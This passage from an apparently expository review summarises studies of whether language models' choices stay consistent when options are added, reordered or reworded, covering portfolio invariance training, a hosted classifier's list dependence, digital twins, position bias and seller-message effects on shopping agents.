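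The invariance score rose from 0.920 to 0.948 for the first target and fell to 0.800 for the second. But both versions had become about twenty times as decisive as the original model. If we convert the scores as before, both versions improved, because the third portfolio's effect fell from the equivalent of 4.2 units of utility before training to 0.1 in the first version and 0.6 in the second.

Teaching the model a utility function does not by itself explain the improvement. An earlier version of the training reached the same two target values of β, but its invariance scores were only 0.355 and 0.587. A model can therefore learn to follow a utility function closely on pairs and still depart from it when a third option is present. The later version added several penalties, including one for changing the odds between two portfolios when a dominated third was added. For the near-neutral target,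 the researchers also changed the training data and some settings, so the penalties may not account for the whole gain.

They also trained three near-neutral models that differed only in how decisive they were. The score fell from 0.948 to 0.857 when they doubled decisiveness, and to 0.496 when they doubled it again. A tester who compares models on this index should therefore report how decisive each one is and count how often the preferred option changes.

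### Adding categories to a list

When the probabilities are estimates, sampling error makes the odds before and after an option is added differ slightly, and any difference lowers an index based on the size of the change. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, dealt with this by running every list twice and subtracting the variation between identical runs.

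They tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. In their main experiments, the text was a customer's request, such as one to a bank, and the options were categories of request. Each question had a right answer, unlike a choice between portfolios. They made 299,463 calls to the model, and fixed their hypotheses and analysis methods before measuring.

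For each request, the researchers started with the right category and the most tempting wrong one, then added a third option. They measured how much this changed the log-odds between the original two, using only requests where each had received at least 5 per cent of the probability in a preliminary run. The table gives the typical size of the change (root mean square) and its average direction when the added option came last.

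| Added option | Typical change, banking requests | Typical change, general requests | Average change towards the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news topic | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Random category from the same set | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Category similar to the right answer | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Category similar to the wrong answer | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

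Identical calls differed by 0.15 to 0.17 in the same comparison. Rajput and colleagues had already removed this variation from the figures in the table, so every kind of addition had an effect beyond noise. A change of 0.20 would turn a probability of 70 per cent into 66 or 74 per cent. Even adding the news topic had an effect of this size on banking requests, although Jev gave that topic about 0.1 per cent of the probability.

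Jev's favourite option changed less often. Adding the paraphrase changed it for 15 per cent of all banking requests, and adding anything else changed it for 5 to 6 per cent. It changed for 1 per cent when the researchers repeated a call without adding anything. Some of these changes may be consistent with α, since an agent can switch to the new option without breaking it.

Adding a category that resembled the wrong answer took probability from that answer, whereas adding the third camera made the camera it resembled more popular. But the third camera was also clearly worse than the one it resembled. A similar category need not be worse, so we can't tell from this experiment how Jev would respond to a true decoy.

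### A paraphrase as a partial copy

The paraphrase served as a clone test, and Jev's average fell between what Luce's axiom and elimination by aspects predict for an exact copy.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Paraphrase of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 0.66 | 0.34 | not available |
| Luce's axiom | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
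| Jev | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The right answer kept nearly all its probability, just as a sensible agent's chance of travelling some other way should barely change when a second bus in a different colour is added. Jev departed from elimination by aspects mainly by giving the paraphrase only a third of the probability that the two wordings shared, when an exact copy should get half. This pattern violates Luce's axiom, but obeying the axiom would have been worse. These averages satisfy regularity because neither original option became more likely, unlike in the earlier paraphrase test, where the original wrong category gained probability.

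Rajput and colleagues also compared Jev with Kev-4B, a small open model that scores each option separately and scales the scores to add up to one. Kev-4B nearly satisfied Luce's axiom, since adding options hardly changed the odds between the others. As a result, the paraphrase took a lot of probability away from the right answer.

### Longer lists

Adding one option has a modest effect, but real lists can be long. Rajput and colleagues kept the two original categories at the top and extended the list to as many as 255 options. With unrelated additions, the typical change in log-odds grew from 0.26 with four options to 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. A change of 1.02 would turn a probability of 70 per cent into 46 or 86. Large numbers of unrelated additions also tended to shift the odds towards the wrong answer, and Jev's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 81.4 per cent. Related categories reduced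 accuracy less, to 83.9 per cent for the longest list.

Suppose a bank sends a request to a human whenever Jev's top category gets less than 70 per cent. If the bank sets this threshold with ten categories and later adds fifty more, the threshold no longer means the same thing, even for requests unrelated to the new categories.

By contrast, putting up to 128 unrelated questions in the same call changed the average probability of the right answer by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So the effect comes from the other options on the list, and a longer input alone does not produce it.

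### What invariance costs

One way to remove the effect is to ask about each option separately. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes/no question about every category and took the one with the highest probability of "yes". Adding options then typically changed the scores by less than 0.02. But Jev picked the right category 8.7 percentage points less often than when it chose from a list. With 128 options, its accuracy was 69 per cent instead of 85 per cent.

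Part of the explanation may be that short labels get some of their meaning from the rest of the list. "Card not working" could cover a declined payment if no other category does, but not if "declined payment" is also available. The same label can therefore stand for a different option when the list changes, much as taking an apple differs from taking the last apple. A model can take this into account only if it reads the whole list rather than one label at a time. Requiring its choice between two labels to stay the same when others are added would then mean making it ignore useful information.

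This does not justify all of Jev's menu dependence, because a news topic gives no information about what a banking category covers. There is also little sign that the shifts help Jev. Its accuracy was 85.5 per cent before one option was added and between 85.3 and 86.1 per cent afterwards. The loss of 8.7 points comes from one particular method of getting invariance, which also changes the question Jev is answering.

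Kev-4B's results support this reading. On difficult requests with only two options, it was right 74.7 per cent of the time and Jev 72.9 per cent, so scoring options separately did not visibly reduce accuracy. With 255 options, Kev-4B's accuracy fell to 58 or 59 per cent, depending on the kind of addition, and Jev's to 63 or 68 per cent. When a model scores options separately, each extra option is another chance for a wrong answer to get the highest score. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

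How much invariance is needed therefore depends on what the options are and what the user does with the answer. A portfolio with a stated return and risk means the same thing on every list, and Buchanan and Foster trained a model to treat it nearly consistently without spoiling its preferences. For categories, a better test is whether the choice stays the same when the added options don't change what the original labels mean. Some change in the odds may be acceptable if a program uses only the best category. A program that compares probabilities from different lists needs invariance, and Rajput and colleagues recommend yes/no questions for that purpose.

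### Decoys and compromises in simulated consumers

Neither of these studies tested the two best-known effects of added options on people's choices. In the attraction effect, adding a decoy that is worse than one of the original options, but not the other, makes the option it is worse than more popular. In the compromise effect, adding a more extreme option makes one of the originals more popular because it now lies in the middle. For example, if a shopper is choosing between a cheap camera and a better one, adding a third that is better still and much more expensive may make the middle one look like a reasonable compromise.

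Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, included the attraction and compromise effects in a large comparison between people and language models imitating them. To make each "digital twin", they gave a model, usually GPT-4.1, one person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and their twins new questions. They prompted the model to allow for human cognitive limitations and biases, but the twins did not reproduce either effect.

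Peng and colleagues treat this as one sign that twins are too rational to stand in for people. In other parts of the project, the twins tended to know the correct answers to factual questions that people got wrong. But the absence of a decoy effect is weak evidence that a model satisfies menu invariance. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 measures, and if nearly all the twins already prefer the same option in a pair, a decoy that favours it can't increase its share of choices much.

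The choice of experiment also matters. The twins showed no default effect (a tendency to keep whatever option is already selected) in a newly designed experiment, but a strong one in a classic published experiment. The researchers suspect the model had learned the expected result from its training data. A language model given a famous decoy problem may show a decoy effect for the same reason, so new products and new numbers make a fairer test.

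### Position in the list

Sensitivity to order is a separate fault from menu dependence and is much easier to find in language models. Buchanan and Foster offered the seven open-weight models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times, and so chose a different portfolio.

| Type of pair | Choices that position decided |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and a lower risk | 0% |
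| One has a higher return but also a higher risk | 14% |
| The two are equally good according to the fitted utilities | 42% |

Letting position break a tie between two equally good options does no harm. The 14 per cent is more worrying, although some of those pairs may also have been close to ties. Letting models reason first increased the average effect of position in all four models tested this way. For Llama 3.1 8B, the odds favouring the first position rose from about 1.2:1 to about 14:1.

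In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in shopping agents. They built a system called ABxLab that alters web pages before an agent sees them, and used it to study 17 models in a simulated online shop. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one of the products in its basket. Thirty people also chose between products in the 50 original pairs.

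People were 4 percentage points more likely to choose the product they saw first, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 points more likely to choose it, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely. Most other models showed no reliable effect on these pairs. But when the researchers gave both products the same rating and price, most models favoured the product they saw second. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the disadvantage of coming first grew from 2 points to 47. The study had no human comparison for the matched pairs, so we do not know whether people would also rely more on order when the products were so similar.

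The position of an added option can change its measured effect. In Rajput and colleagues' experiment, a category similar to the wrong answer changed the log-odds by an average of 0.18 when it came first and 0.10 when it came last. A tester would therefore underestimate the effect by always putting the new option last and overestimate it by always putting it first.

### Wording and sellers' claims

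Cherep and colleagues also added short messages to product pages, such as "This product is a best seller!" These messages made people about 10 percentage points more likely to choose the product. The effect was 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 31 for GPT-4o. The researchers describe agents as more easily influenced than people, which is true on average across all the features they varied. With the original product pairs, though, nine of the 17 models reacted less to the messages than people did. Models differed more when the products had equal ratings and prices, and the effect for GPT-4o rose to 62 points.

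Reacting to a message can be reasonable. An expert's recommendation is evidence of quality if it is genuine, and the agents knew nothing about what their user wanted. When the researchers told the agents that the user distrusted expert recommendations, the effect of such messages almost disappeared.

How often a model chooses an option may not show how strongly it was influenced. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added a seller's claim to one of two closely matched products and then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Under six conditions, models chose the product in at least 95 per cent of trials when the prices were equal, but the price increase needed to cancel the claim's advantage ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent.

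Two of the messages, "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", contained the same information, yet the positive version carried one of the largest premiums in the study, which makes this a clear framing effect. Buecheler and colleagues worked only with pairs, but a tester could apply the same method to added options by finding how much the price of one of the original options would have to change to cancel a decoy's effect. This measure would avoid the main problem with the odds index, which is that it depends heavily on how decisively a model chooses.

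In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov changed the description of the purchase but not the products. Twelve models chose between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. Every model chose the better product more often when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure than when it suggested a routine purchase, and on average the models were more than twice as likely to choose it. The effect was largest when a model had no clear initial preference, which is also when position most affected the models that chose portfolios.

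This change in choices agrees with earlier research on people, although the study itself had no human participants. According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, people buying for pleasure care more about quality and less about price. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both changes. A model's choices can therefore shift in the same direction as people's without the changes in weighting that the theory describes. The shift is not necessarily inconsistent, since someone who mentions buying a treat gives the model a reason to recommend the better product.
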